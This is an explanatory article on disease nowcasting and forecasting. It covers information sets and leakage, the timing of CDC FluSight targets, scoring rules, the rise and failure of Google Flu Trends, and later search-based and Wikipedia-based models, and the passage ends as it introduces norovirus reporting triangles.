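# Nowcasting and forecasting disease levels: what each may use as input, and how to compare them

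## What a nowcast and a forecast may each know

Official figures on infectious disease lag behind the illness they measure. A patient falls ill and sees a doctor some days later, the clinic reports the visit, and a health agency adds up the reports and publishes a figure, which it may change as late reports come in. In the 2010s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released its main flu indicator six days after the end of the week it covered. Statisticians fill the gap with nowcasts and forecasts. A nowcast is an estimate of how much disease there is at present, made before the official figure is out or complete. A forecast is a prediction for weeks that have not begun. The word "nowcast" comes from meteorology, where it means a forecast for the next few hours. Economists borrowed it for estimates of the current quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) that come out before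 the official figure.

A nowcast and a forecast often come from the same model and go to the same hospital managers and health officials, but they differ in the data available when they are made. On a Wednesday, a nowcast of the current week can use three days of that week's web searches and perhaps some early clinic reports, while a forecast for a week that starts in ten days has no such data for its target week. A forecast may therefore have a larger error than a nowcast even when the models are equally good.

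### Two dates for every number

The *target week* is the week whose disease level the forecaster estimates. The *issue date* is the day the forecaster finalizes the estimate.

Every number in a surveillance database also has two dates: the week it describes, $w$, and the day the agency published that version, $v$. We write $x_w^{(v)}$ for the value of a series $x$ for week $w$ in the version published on day $v$. The flu figure for one week in January can have one value in the following Friday's release and another a week later, with the same $w$ but a different $v$. These revisions can be large enough to matter. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019) found in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* that first US flu figures later moved by up to a quarter in either direction. We write $y_w$, with no version, for the official figure once revisions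 have settled, which is usually the target of an estimate.

The *information set* on issue date $s$ is then

$$I_s = \{\, x_w^{(v)} : v \le s \,\},$$

that is, every value of every series, for any week at all, that somebody had published by day $s$. The condition is on $v$ alone. So a value for a past week can lie outside the set: if CDC corrected a January figure in July, the corrected figure was not available to a forecaster in February, even though the January week was long over. And a value for a future week can lie inside it, next month's school holidays being the obvious case. A test on past dates that uses values from outside $I_s$ suffers from *leakage*, and its results will usually look better than the model could have managed at the time.

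CDC has run a flu forecasting contest, FluSight, every season since 2013–14, and its rule on inputs was close to this definition. Entrants could use the official flu series and any other data released before the deadline (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018, *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*). To reconstruct those inputs years later, a researcher needs the versions of the data available at the time. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) recommends a database that stamps each record with the date it arrived.

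With this notation, all the estimates have the form "the probability of each possible $y_w$, given $I_s$", and three names cover the cases:

- A *backcast* is for a week whose figure the agency has already published. It estimates what that figure will become after revision.
- A *nowcast* is for a week that has begun or just ended by day $s$, and whose official figure is missing or incomplete.
- A *forecast* is for a week that begins after day $s$.

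Some sources define these terms differently. Lauer and colleagues define a forecast as any quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on data that have been observed. In their example, it is 1 May and the data run to 1 April, so an estimate for 15 April is a forecast even though that date has passed. They treat a nowcast as a special case of a forecast. CDC's *Nowcasts*, a set of training slides, defines a nowcast more narrowly, as an estimate of current disease burden from partially reported data. An estimate from web searches alone, for a week with no reports yet, would fit that definition awkwardly.

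Partial reports show the two dates at work. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) — the mpox paper — writes the number of events on day $o$ as a sum over reporting delays $d$:

$$y(o) = \sum_{d=0}^{\infty} y_d(o),$$

where $y_d(o)$ is the number of events of day $o$ that reached the database $d$ days later. The publication day $v$ is just $o + d$. On issue date $s$ the terms with $o + d \le s$ have arrived, the others have not, and the nowcast has to supply them. A simulated outbreak in a training course, NFIDD's *Combining nowcasting and forecasting*, gives a feel for the sizes. With the delays in that simulation, about 13% of cases are in the database one day after symptoms begin, 69% after three days and 98% after seven. Of 43 people who fell ill on the day before the cutoff, the database held 8. Modellers can scale such a count up from past delays, but a raw count of 8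 would look like the end of the epidemic.

The course also describes a nowcaster as having some data from the dates in question and a forecaster as having none, with a continuum between them. This seems right, and it is a reason to ask how much data a nowcast had, not only whether it was a nowcast.

### The flu calendar of the 2010s

The FluSight contest shows how hard the labels "nowcast" and "forecast" can be to apply in practice. Its data came from ILINet, a network of more than 2,000 outpatient clinics and practices that reported how many patients they saw and how many of them had influenza-like illness. This was defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than flu. CDC weighted the reports by state population and published the percentage of patients with influenza-like illness each week.

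Reporting week $t$ ran from Sunday to Saturday. Its first figure usually appeared on Friday of week $t+1$, and forecasts were typically due on Monday of week $t+2$. Each team predicted the four weeks after the last published one, known as "1 week ahead" to "4 weeks ahead".

In the 2015–16 contest, if week $t$ ended on Saturday 23 January 2016, its first figure came out on Friday 29 January and forecasts were due on Monday 1 February. The "1 week ahead" target was the week of 24–30 January, which had ended two days before the deadline. The "2 weeks ahead" target was the week that had begun on Sunday 31 January, so only the last two targets were entirely in the future.

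Two papers coauthored by Logan Brooks classify the second target, week $t+2$, differently. In the procedure of Brooks and colleagues, a backcaster handles the weeks up to $t$, a nowcaster handles week $t+1$, and a forecaster handles week $t+2$ onward. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (2019), by Reich, Brooks and colleagues, treats both $t+1$ and $t+2$ as nowcasts because both weeks are at or before the current time.

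| Target | Days | State on Monday 1 February | First official figure | Brooks and colleagues | Reich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 24–30 January | Over | 5 February | Nowcast | Nowcast |
| 2 weeks ahead | 31 January–6 February | In its second day | 12 February | Forecast | Nowcast |
| 3 weeks ahead | 7–13 February | Begins in 6 days | 19 February | Forecast | Forecast |
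| 4 weeks ahead | 14–20 February | Begins in 13 days | 26 February | Forecast | Forecast |

Neither usage is a mistake. The first puts the boundary one week after the last published figure and the second puts it at the issue date. The *horizon* of a prediction is the distance to the target week from some starting point, and the number means little until one knows the starting point. If $h_{\text{pub}}$ is the distance from the last published week and $h_{\text{issue}}$ the distance from the week of the issue date, then on this calendar

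$$h_{\text{issue}} = h_{\text{pub}} - 2,$$

so that horizons 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1, 0, 1 and 2. CDC's own evaluation, McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, says as much in words: the four targets were the past week, the present week, and one and two weeks in the future. It still calls all four short-term forecasts.

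The number of days in a forecast horizon that have already passed when the forecast is made varies between surveillance systems, and sometimes within one report. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) includes a report produced on 1 August 2025 with forecasts 28 days ahead. The 28 days are counted from the last day of data, which was 27 July for COVID-19 and 19 July for flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus), so 5 of them had already passed for COVID-19 and 13 for flu and RSV. The gap was longer in Lauer's work on dengue in Thailand. Only 75% of cases reached the health ministry within ten weeks, so the team discarded the last twelve weeks of data and forecast from there. The first step therefore predicted conditions almost three months earlier. Lauer and colleagues handle this by tying each forecast to a stated time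 $t$ and allowing negative steps. If $t$ is week 45, a "−1-step-ahead" forecast is for week 44.

Others use one term for both nowcasts and forecasts. A US project that collects estimates of which coronavirus variants are circulating asks for daily values from 31 days before its Wednesday nowcast date to 10 days after it. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) calls all 42 values nowcasts for simplicity. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026) offers forecasts for "this week and the next 2 weeks", but 1 April was a Wednesday, so the first week was already nearly half over. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools*, from spring 2026, defines nowcasting models as those that predict "today or this week" from incomplete or lagged data, yet lists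 this CDC product among the forecasting tools.

*Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) uses the two terms mainly to describe reporting, rather than the present and future of the disease. It separates the date on which a COVID-19 case was registered from the date on which it appeared in the reports. In this paper, nowcasting means completing the total for a past registration date, and forecasting means predicting how many cases will be *reported* on a coming day, whenever they were registered. Predicting future registrations takes both, which the paper calls "forenowcasting".

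### Which inputs exist for which week

The table below follows the flu calendar, with Monday 1 February 2016 as the issue date. The last column is two weeks after the issue week, which the contest calls "4 weeks ahead".

| Input | Past week (24–30 January) | Current week (31 January–6 February) | Two weeks ahead (14–20 February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official past values | Yes; the newest is one week older than the target | Yes; two weeks older | Yes; four weeks older |
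| Partial counts for the target week | Yes, in systems that release them early; for ILINet nothing until Friday | Only for days already over, with most reports still to come | None |
| Same-week proxy signals, such as searches | Yes, for all seven days | Only for the days so far | None |
| Weather | Measured | Measured for the days so far, a weather forecast for the rest | A weather forecast or the seasonal average |
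| Holidays | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An estimate for the current week is called a nowcast whether it is made on Monday or Friday. On Monday, that week's column is nearly as empty as next week's, but by Friday it is much fuller.

Holidays are the only input that is equally useful however far ahead a model predicts, and they matter for this flu indicator. Brooks and colleagues found that the percentage tends to rise sharply around holidays, partly because people with minor complaints stay away from the doctor, which shrinks the denominator. The percentage often peaks in the last week of December. A model can predict this months ahead by comparing each week with the same week in earlier years.

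A forecaster has to predict the target week's weather before using it as an input. A test that gives the model the temperatures measured that week uses data that did not exist on the issue date. It is also unclear how much weather data helps. Lauer and colleagues write that for dengue, climate data improved forecasts of outbreak timing in Brazil and helped less in Mexico, and that the final model for Thailand left out both temperature and rainfall.

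The remaining inputs are signals from the target week itself, such as search volume. These work for nowcasts because searches and doctor visits rise together. A forecast for two weeks ahead cannot use this relation directly, because that week's searches have not happened yet. It can still use a same-week signal in one of three ways.

If people search for symptoms some time before they are admitted to hospital, today's searches can help predict later admissions. The modeller then has to train on the relation between searches and later admissions, which will often be weaker than the same-week relation. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) uses a similar lagged setup for flu, COVID-19 and RSV hospital admissions. For each horizon from one to four weeks, it pairs predictors from week $t$ or earlier with admissions in the target week, which preserves what it calls the "forecast-time information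 set". This rule restricts which week a predictor describes, but the modeller needs a separate rule for when the value was published.

The forecaster can also predict the signal and use the prediction as input, as with weather. This may not help with searches, since a prediction of flu searches two weeks from now would be based largely on the flu history the model already has.

The third way is to improve the starting point. Suppose the last published figure is 2.0% and a model projects a rise of 0.3 points a week, so it predicts 2.9% for three weeks later. If search data give an estimate of 2.6% for the first of those three weeks, the same model can start from there and predict 3.2% for the third, without any data from that target week. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* does this by estimating the missing week from Google searches,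 Twitter and Wikipedia, appending the estimate to the CDC series, and generating forecasts from the longer series.

The simple version treats the estimate of 2.6% as if it were a measurement. Brooks and colleagues describe a more careful procedure. They randomly draw one plausible revised history for the weeks up to $t$, then a value for week $t+1$ from the nowcaster given that history, then the remaining weeks from the forecaster given both. Repeating this many times produces a set of curves whose spread reflects uncertainty about the past and the present as well as the future.

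### Three yardsticks

A *persistence baseline* repeats the last available official value. If the newest figure on 1 February is 2.0%, the baseline predicts 2.0% for all four target weeks. If the final figures turn out to be 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% and 3.2%, its errors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 percentage points, or 0.7 on average. A model that predicted 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.6% and 2.8% has an average error of 0.25. Its relative error is 0.25 divided by 0.7, or 0.36, and any value under 1 means the model beats the baseline. The comparison is fair only if the baseline uses the figure available on the forecast date, so if CDC later corrects the 2.0% to 2.1%, the baseline's prediction is still 2.0%.

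Persistence is much easier to beat when disease levels are rising steeply than when they barely move. The early FluSight evaluations used another benchmark, the historical average for the time of year, which ignores the current season.

The *log score* of a probabilistic forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. If the true value fell in a range to which one team gave a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, their scores are $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$ and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$. A probability of zero scores minus infinity, which would make a team's average for the whole season minus infinity, so CDC set a floor of −10. Evaluators often make an average log score easier to read by exponentiating it, which turns it back into a probability. A team that gave 0.3 one week and 0.1 the next has an average forecast score of $\sqrt{0.3 \times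 0.1} \approx 0.17$.

CDC's version of the log score also counted the neighbouring ranges as correct. A team that gave 0.3 to the true range, and 0.2 and 0.25 to the ranges on either side, would score $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* that, under this version, a team that cared only about its score could gain by submitting something other than its real beliefs. The plain log score is what statisticians call "proper", meaning that a team gets its best expected score by submitting its real beliefs.

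McGowan and colleagues report that in 2015–16 the median team's national score was 0.66 at "1 week ahead", 0.41 at "2 weeks ahead", 0.31 at "3 weeks ahead" and 0.29 at "4 weeks ahead". The historical average scored about 0.40 at all four, as expected of a method that uses no data from the current season. The median team therefore clearly beat the historical average only for the week that was already over. It roughly matched it for the week in progress and did worse for the two weeks still to come. Part of the shortfall is an artefact, since four of the fourteen models joined late and took the minimum score for every week they missed. A plain average of all the submissions scored from 0.72 down to 0.47 and beat the historical average throughout.

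The *weighted interval score* (WIS), which the large forecasting projects took up during the COVID-19 pandemic, is for predictions given as ranges, and lower is better. It starts from the interval score, which for a single range is the width plus a penalty if the truth falls outside:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the range missed}).$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range and $\alpha$ is the probability the forecaster left outside it, so 0.1 for a 90% range. Missing a 90% range costs more per unit than missing a 50% range. The WIS combines $K$ such ranges with the median $m$:

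$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose a forecaster expects 100 hospital admissions, with a 50% range of 90–110 and a 90% range of 70–130, and 120 patients arrive. The 50% range scores $20 + 4 \times 10 = 60$. The 90% range contains 120, so it scores only its width, also 60. The WIS is $(10 + 15 + 3)/2.5 = 11.2$. A rival forecast with the same median but ranges of 98–102 and 95–105 gets a worse WIS of 17.8 because its ranges are too narrow. A forecast of 100 with no range gets 20, the absolute error.

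The WIS is in the units of the quantity predicted, so a large state's errors outweigh a small state's in any total. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing by the baseline's WIS on the same targets. The persistence baseline therefore needs ranges too, usually built from the last official value as the median and a spread based on past week-to-week changes.

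## Google Flu Trends: estimating this week's flu from searches

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a public website that estimated flu levels from Google searches. Google opened it in November 2008 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. Search volume is a *proxy signal*, an indirect measure of disease that is available before the official figure. GFT became the best-known example, first as a success of big data and later as a warning about it. Both reputations come from its nowcasts. Researchers later used the same kind of signal in forecasts, with results that depend a good deal on how they set up the test.

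### How it worked

Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and CDC described the method in *Nature*. They started from the 50 million most common search queries in the US between 2003 and 2007 and counted the weekly searches for each. A program then fitted a regression of CDC's flu indicator on each query and ranked the queries by how closely they followed the indicator. GFT used the top 45 queries, which Google did not publish. The procedure needed no medical knowledge.

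Let $q_w$ be the share of US searches in week $w$ that matched one of the 45 queries. The model was

$$\operatorname{logit}(y_w) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(q_w) + \varepsilon_w, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At the low percentages typical of flu, the logit is close to a plain logarithm, so with $\beta_1$ near 1, doubling the search share roughly doubles the estimate. The team fitted the coefficients on four flu seasons and applied them to each new week's searches, changing them only when Google revised the model in 2009, 2013 and 2014. GFT did not use last week's CDC figure as an input, so its estimates could drift away from the official series for months without being corrected by the equation.

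GFT published its final estimate for a week on the Sunday after the week ended, and CDC published its first figure on the following Friday. On a Monday, a health official had a CDC figure for the week that had ended nine days earlier and a GFT estimate for the week that had ended two days earlier. This five-day head start was useful only if the GFT estimate was more accurate than a guess from older CDC figures. In New York City, GFT saved no time because the health department counted flu-like visits to emergency departments with a lag of about one day.

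### What went wrong

GFT followed the official data closely in the years used to build it and much less closely afterwards. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of GFT with official data for the US, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. During the fitting period, the original model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the official data that its estimates account for, was 0.91 nationally and 0.89 in New York City. From then until August 2009, it was 0.64 nationally and 0.03 in New York City.

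The drop came largely from the H1N1 flu pandemic, which reached the US in spring 2009. It arrived out of season and mostly infected young people, and the four flu seasons used to fit the model included nothing like it. The table gives the peak percentage of visits for flu-like illness in three epidemics, next to the peak GFT estimated in real time.

| Epidemic | US, official | US, GFT | New York City, official | New York City, GFT |
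|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 5.9% | 12.7% |

GFT's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August 2009. Some accounts wrongly describe GFT as overestimating flu during the 2009 outbreak, including *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*. Google rebuilt the model that September, using the first 20 weeks of pandemic data, and replaced the published history with the new model's estimates. GFT's total for illness above the normal baseline in spring 2009 was 3% of the official total in the old series and 94% in the new one. A researcher who tested GFT on the new series would wrongly conclude that it caught the spring wave, because the new model was built with data from that wave (leakage).

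The rebuilt model did well for three years, then failed in the other direction by overestimating flu in the 2012–13 season. It put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early, the peak three weeks too late and the total excess illness at 2.7 times the official figure. Yet the $R^2$ for that season was 0.90. Correlation ignores scale, so a series that is double the truth every week correlates perfectly with it. Google and CDC staff had relied on correlations when they judged that the original model performed well during the 2009 pandemic. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking the timing of the start and peak and the total size of the epidemic.

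Nobody outside Google could establish the cause, because the queries were secret. Olson and colleagues suspected that news coverage had changed how people searched. If a frightening news report makes healthy people look up flu symptoms, $q_w$ rises and the equation overestimates flu. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, David Lazer and colleagues (2014) pointed to a change in Google's search engine, which around 2011 began suggesting related terms to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. This would have produced more health searches for the same amount of flu. They also criticised how Google selected the queries. With 50 million candidates and only a few winters of data, some queries will match the flu season by chance or because they are also seasonal, as searches for high school basketball did.

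Lazer and colleagues found that GFT had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. They also projected the current week without GFT, using CDC's older figures and the time of year, and got a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for GFT. This extended a 2010 finding by Sharad Goel and colleagues that GFT was not much better than a straight line through the two most recent CDC figures. If those are 1.8% and 2.0%, the line gives 2.2% for the next week.

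In the same test, Lazer and colleagues tried a third model that combined GFT with the lagged CDC figures, and the error fell to 0.232. So although GFT was a poor estimate by itself, it contained information about the current week that the older CDC figures lacked.

### Official history, with and without searches

The question for a nowcast is how much searches add to what the forecaster already has. On issue date $s$, at the end of week $w$, one can fit two models:

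$$\text{history alone:}\quad \hat y_w = a + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j\, x_{w-j}^{(s)}$$

$$\text{history plus searches:}\quad \hat y_w = a' + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi'_j\, x_{w-j}^{(s)} + \beta\, q_w$$

The nowcasts with and without searches have the same issue date and use the same versions of CDC's past figures, so the difference in their errors measures how much the searches help. Most early critics compared GFT with the final CDC figure, which measures GFT's error but not how much the searches add to CDC's past figures.

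Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, compared two models on US data from January 2010 to September 2013. The first used only past flu data. It was an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and recent prediction errors. The second was the same model with the Google Flu Trends (GFT) estimate for the current week as an extra input. Adding GFT cut the mean absolute error by 14.4%, but this is an in-sample figure, since both models were fitted to the whole period, including the weeks they were estimating.

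They then repeated the test out of sample, estimating each week with models fitted only on the preceding weeks. GFT now cut the error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on how many past weeks went into the fit. A good part of the 52.7% gain came from a weak baseline. The training window was only four weeks, which is very little data for an ARIMA model, and the history-only model's median error was 0.137 points, compared with about 0.095 for windows of 8, 16 and 32 weeks. The cuts of 21.3% with 16 weeks of training and 16.0% with 32 weeks are better guides to what searches add.

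Preis and Moat cautiously assumed that CDC's figures were always only one week late. But they downloaded the CDC series in December 2013, after revisions, so both models had cleaner past figures than anyone had at the time. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. The history-only model relies more on the newest CDC figure, so I would guess that it gained more from the revisions and that real-time data would have made searches look somewhat better.

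ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", applied the same idea with many more inputs. Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published it in 2015. In place of GFT's single number, it uses the search volumes of 100 separate queries alongside a year of official figures:

$$y_w = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52} \alpha_j\, y_{w-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{100} \beta_i\, q_{i,w} + \varepsilon_w,$$

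where the flu series is on the logit scale and the searches are in logarithms. The model refits all its coefficients every week on the latest two years of data. That is 153 coefficients for 104 weeks, more unknowns than observations, so the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A query that stops following flu loses its weight over the following months. *Bit by Bit* credits ARGO and the combined model of Lazer and colleagues with avoiding both of GFT's problems, the weak performance against simple baselines and the drift.

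Refitting corrects a model slowly, though, when its training window is long. If searches per flu case suddenly double, most of the data in the window still reflects the old ratio, so the model will overestimate flu until enough new weeks have come in.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that GFT's bad reputation was partly undeserved. Google had offered it as a supplement to official surveillance, but critics had mostly judged it as a replacement. They had also treated CDC's final figures as if they had been available immediately, although CDC's first release has errors too. Kandula and Shaman compared both GFT and the first release with the final figures, using mean squared error. Excluding 2012–13, GFT's error was 0.364, about 2.5 times the first release's 0.143. In the region that includes California, the two were nearly equal. In 2012–13,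 GFT's error was more than 30 times that of the first release.

They then corrected GFT with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the last three CDC figures and the last four GFT estimates, including the one for the week CDC had not yet published. For the season in progress they used CDC's first releases, so their inputs were closer than Preis and Moat's to the data available at the time. The table shows the mean squared error of three estimates for the unpublished week.

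| Season | CDC history alone | GFT as published | GFT corrected with CDC history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

Kandula and Shaman describe the "history alone" column as the error of CDC's first release, and conclude that corrected GFT was more accurate than that release. This seems to be a mistake. The column averages 0.326 over the five seasons, which is more than twice the error of the first releases and almost exactly the 0.327 they report elsewhere for one-week-ahead forecasts from CDC history. Corrected GFT beat a projection from older figures, which is the comparison that matters on the issue date, but it probably did not beat the figure CDC published five days later.

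On these numbers, the critics were right about GFT as Google published it, which was less accurate than CDC history alone in four of five seasons. But Kandula and Shaman were right that the searches were useful, since combining them with CDC history improved on the history alone in every season except 2012–13. That season, the correction removed 89% of GFT's error, but the result was still less accurate than an estimate that ignored searches.

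### Pushing the signal into the future

At the end of week $w$, the regression for the current week and the lagged regression that a forecast for $h$ weeks later needs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{nowcast:}\quad y_w &= a + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j\, x_{w-j}^{(s)} + \beta\, q_w + \varepsilon_w \\
\text{forecast:}\quad y_{w+h} &= a_h + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_{h,j}\, x_{w-j}^{(s)} + \beta_h\, q_w + \varepsilon_{w+h}
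\end{aligned}$$

Both equations have the same data on the right-hand side. Only the target changes, and the modeller has to estimate new coefficients for each $h$. In a test on past dates, the file already contains $q_{w+h}$, so the modeller can easily put it into the second equation by accident and turn the forecast back into a nowcast.

Generous, Fairchild and colleagues (2014), in *Global disease monitoring and forecasting with Wikipedia*, tried a simple version of the lagged regression at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They took counts of visits to Wikipedia articles, using language as a stand-in for country, and studied 14 combinations of disease and place over about three years. For each one they picked the ten articles whose traffic correlated best with the official case counts and fitted a linear regression on those ten. They then shifted the page views against the case counts one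 day at a time, up to 28 days in each direction, and refitted the model at each shift. These are the $R^2$ values for some of the cases they counted as successes:

| Disease and country | Same day | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, United States | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Flu, Japan | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Flu, Poland | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
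| Flu, Thailand | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Dengue, Brazil | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Dengue, Thailand | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Page views fit US flu cases as well a week ahead as on the same day, but clearly worse four weeks ahead. Generous and colleagues suggest three reasons why page views might change before cases do. Readers' interest may follow the season, news coverage may prompt it, or people may look up an illness they see around them shortly before they catch it. Only the last would make page views a real early signal of infection.

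These numbers are weaker evidence for forecasting than they look, because they are in-sample fits in which the regression had already used the weeks it was "forecasting". Ten predictors can also fit a short series fairly well by chance. The Thai dengue series has about 37 monthly points, and ten columns of pure noise would give an expected $R^2$ of about 0.28 on a series of that length. Choosing the best ten articles would raise it further. Chance fitting may be why the Thai dengue fit improves at 28 days, which would otherwise be odd.

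The regressions also left out official past case counts. Flu levels change gradually, so this week's level is a good predictor of the level in two weeks, and any signal that tracks flu now will correlate with flu then. To show that page views improve a forecast, one would have to add them to a model that already uses those counts.

Kandula and Shaman added the corrected GFT estimate to the end of the CDC series and ran an ARIMA forecast from there. The mean squared error fell from 0.611 to 0.459 at two weeks past the last CDC figure, from 0.907 to 0.700 at three weeks, and from 1.199 to 0.968 at four weeks. One more week of real CDC data would turn a four-week forecast into a three-week one, cutting the error from 1.199 to about 0.907. The GFT estimate achieved nearly four-fifths of that reduction at four weeks, and about half of the equivalent reduction at two weeks. The Los Alamos group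 ran a similar test with a stronger forecasting model and found smaller benefits.

Zimmer, Leuba and colleagues (2018), in *Use of daily Internet search query data improves real-time projections of influenza*, fed the signal to an epidemic model instead of a regression. Their data were visits to five Wikipedia articles, among them "Influenza" and "Oseltamivir" (a flu drug), rather than the search queries mentioned in the title. They converted the visits into an estimate of CDC's indicator with a same-week regression that other researchers had published in 2015. That regression also uses last week's CDC figure, with a coefficient of 0.955, so the estimate starts close to last week's level and the page views adjust it.

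The epidemic model divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Recovered people gradually lose their immunity, and the virus spreads faster or slower with the humidity. Each new observation changes the weights on 1,000 candidate sets of parameters, and simulations from the better-fitting sets give the forecast. Zimmer and colleagues ran this for seven seasons between 2008–09 and 2015–16 and compared three ways of using Wikipedia with a baseline that had only CDC data:

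- With weekly page views held back until CDC's figure for the same week was out, the forecasts were about as good as the baseline, and slightly worse one week ahead.
- With weekly page views used as soon as they existed, the forecasts beat the baseline in every season. The gain was largest one and two weeks ahead and more modest at four weeks.
- With daily page views used at once, the forecasts one week ahead did not change, because both versions used the same nowcast. Two weeks ahead they were 6% worse than with weekly page views, and at three and four weeks they were 38% and 409% better on the log score.

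A percentage change in a log score is hard to interpret because even a small change is a large percentage when the score is near zero. The width of the forecast range is easier to interpret. Daily data narrowed the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile by 0.24 percentage points at two weeks, 0.76 at three and 1.64 at four, and the ranges still contained the true value more than 90% of the time.

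Early data move the starting point forward by a week, which matters a lot for a one-week forecast and less for a four-week one. Daily data give the model seven readings a week for estimating how fast the epidemic is growing, and an error in that rate compounds with every week of the forecast. Zimmer and colleagues found that daily data reduced uncertainty about the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at that point in the epidemic.

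The study was retrospective and used information that would not have been available at the time. It treated CDC's final figures as available after seven days, which probably favoured the CDC-only baseline. It also applied one set of regression coefficients, published in 2015, to seasons as early as 2008–09, and its main results use the method of smoothing the daily data that seemed to perform best. Both of these choices favoured Wikipedia.

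### Search signals in 2025 and 2026

After closing GFT, Google let researchers query its search data directly, so anyone with access could build a model and publish how it worked. Google reports a query as zero when too few people search for it, which limits the data's use for small places. Kandula and Shaman suspect that a similar rule explains why GFT's errors were larger in small states. Their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in the severe 2017–18 season or the long 2018–19 season.

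Researchers are still working on the problems that GFT exposed. *Learning from pandemics* (2026) studies how to choose and group search terms to make nowcasts more reliable, and notes that searches have also been used to track dengue, avian flu and Zika. Most work with Google data has covered Europe and the US, according to *Deep recurrent models for forecasting infectious diseases* (2025), which studies Saudi Arabia. In China, *Multisource Early Warning Framework Integrating Regional Pathogen Surveillance and Baidu Index Data* (2026) combines laboratory surveillance in Beijing with searches on Baidu, the country's main search engine. The Beijing test was retrospective, like most in this field.

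The main exception is an American early-warning system that ran live from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The team includes Yang and Santillana, who helped develop ARGO. The system combines Google search trends with official data to track flu-like illness and hospital admissions for flu and RSV in all 50 states. It uses a vote among several algorithms to predict whether an outbreak is about to start or peak.

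In that season it detected 98.0% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and 97.0% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its alarms were correct. The test was prospective, with alarms issued before the outcomes, so it avoids the leakage that affects the older studies. However, it covers only one winter, and flu tends to rise in many states at around the same time, so 50 states give far fewer than 50 independent tests.

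The system also differs from GFT in that it forecasts when an outbreak will start or peak, while GFT estimated the level of flu in the current week. Its detection rates reflect the whole system, including its official data. Measuring what the searches contribute would require running the system again on the same dates without them.

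## Norovirus in England: completing counts that are still arriving

Search data help a nowcast because they come from the target week. The official count for that week can help for the same reason, even while incomplete. If 60 of this week's cases have already reached the database, the final total is at least 60, and past reporting delays can help estimate how many more will come.

Norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea, is a good test case because reports of it arrive slowly. Laboratories in England must notify the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) of positive tests, but they are not required to do so within a week. The agency therefore leaves the newest week out of its official reports. The *National norovirus and rotavirus report week 4 report* (2024), for example, has data up to 14 January, the end of week 2. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting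 methods*, tested whether a model could estimate the missing week's count.

### The reporting triangle

Modellers arrange the counts in a table with a row for each day or week on which clinics took samples and a column for each delay until the result was reported. Here is an invented example at the end of week 4:

| Week of sample | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far | Nowcast |
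|---|---|---|---|---|---|
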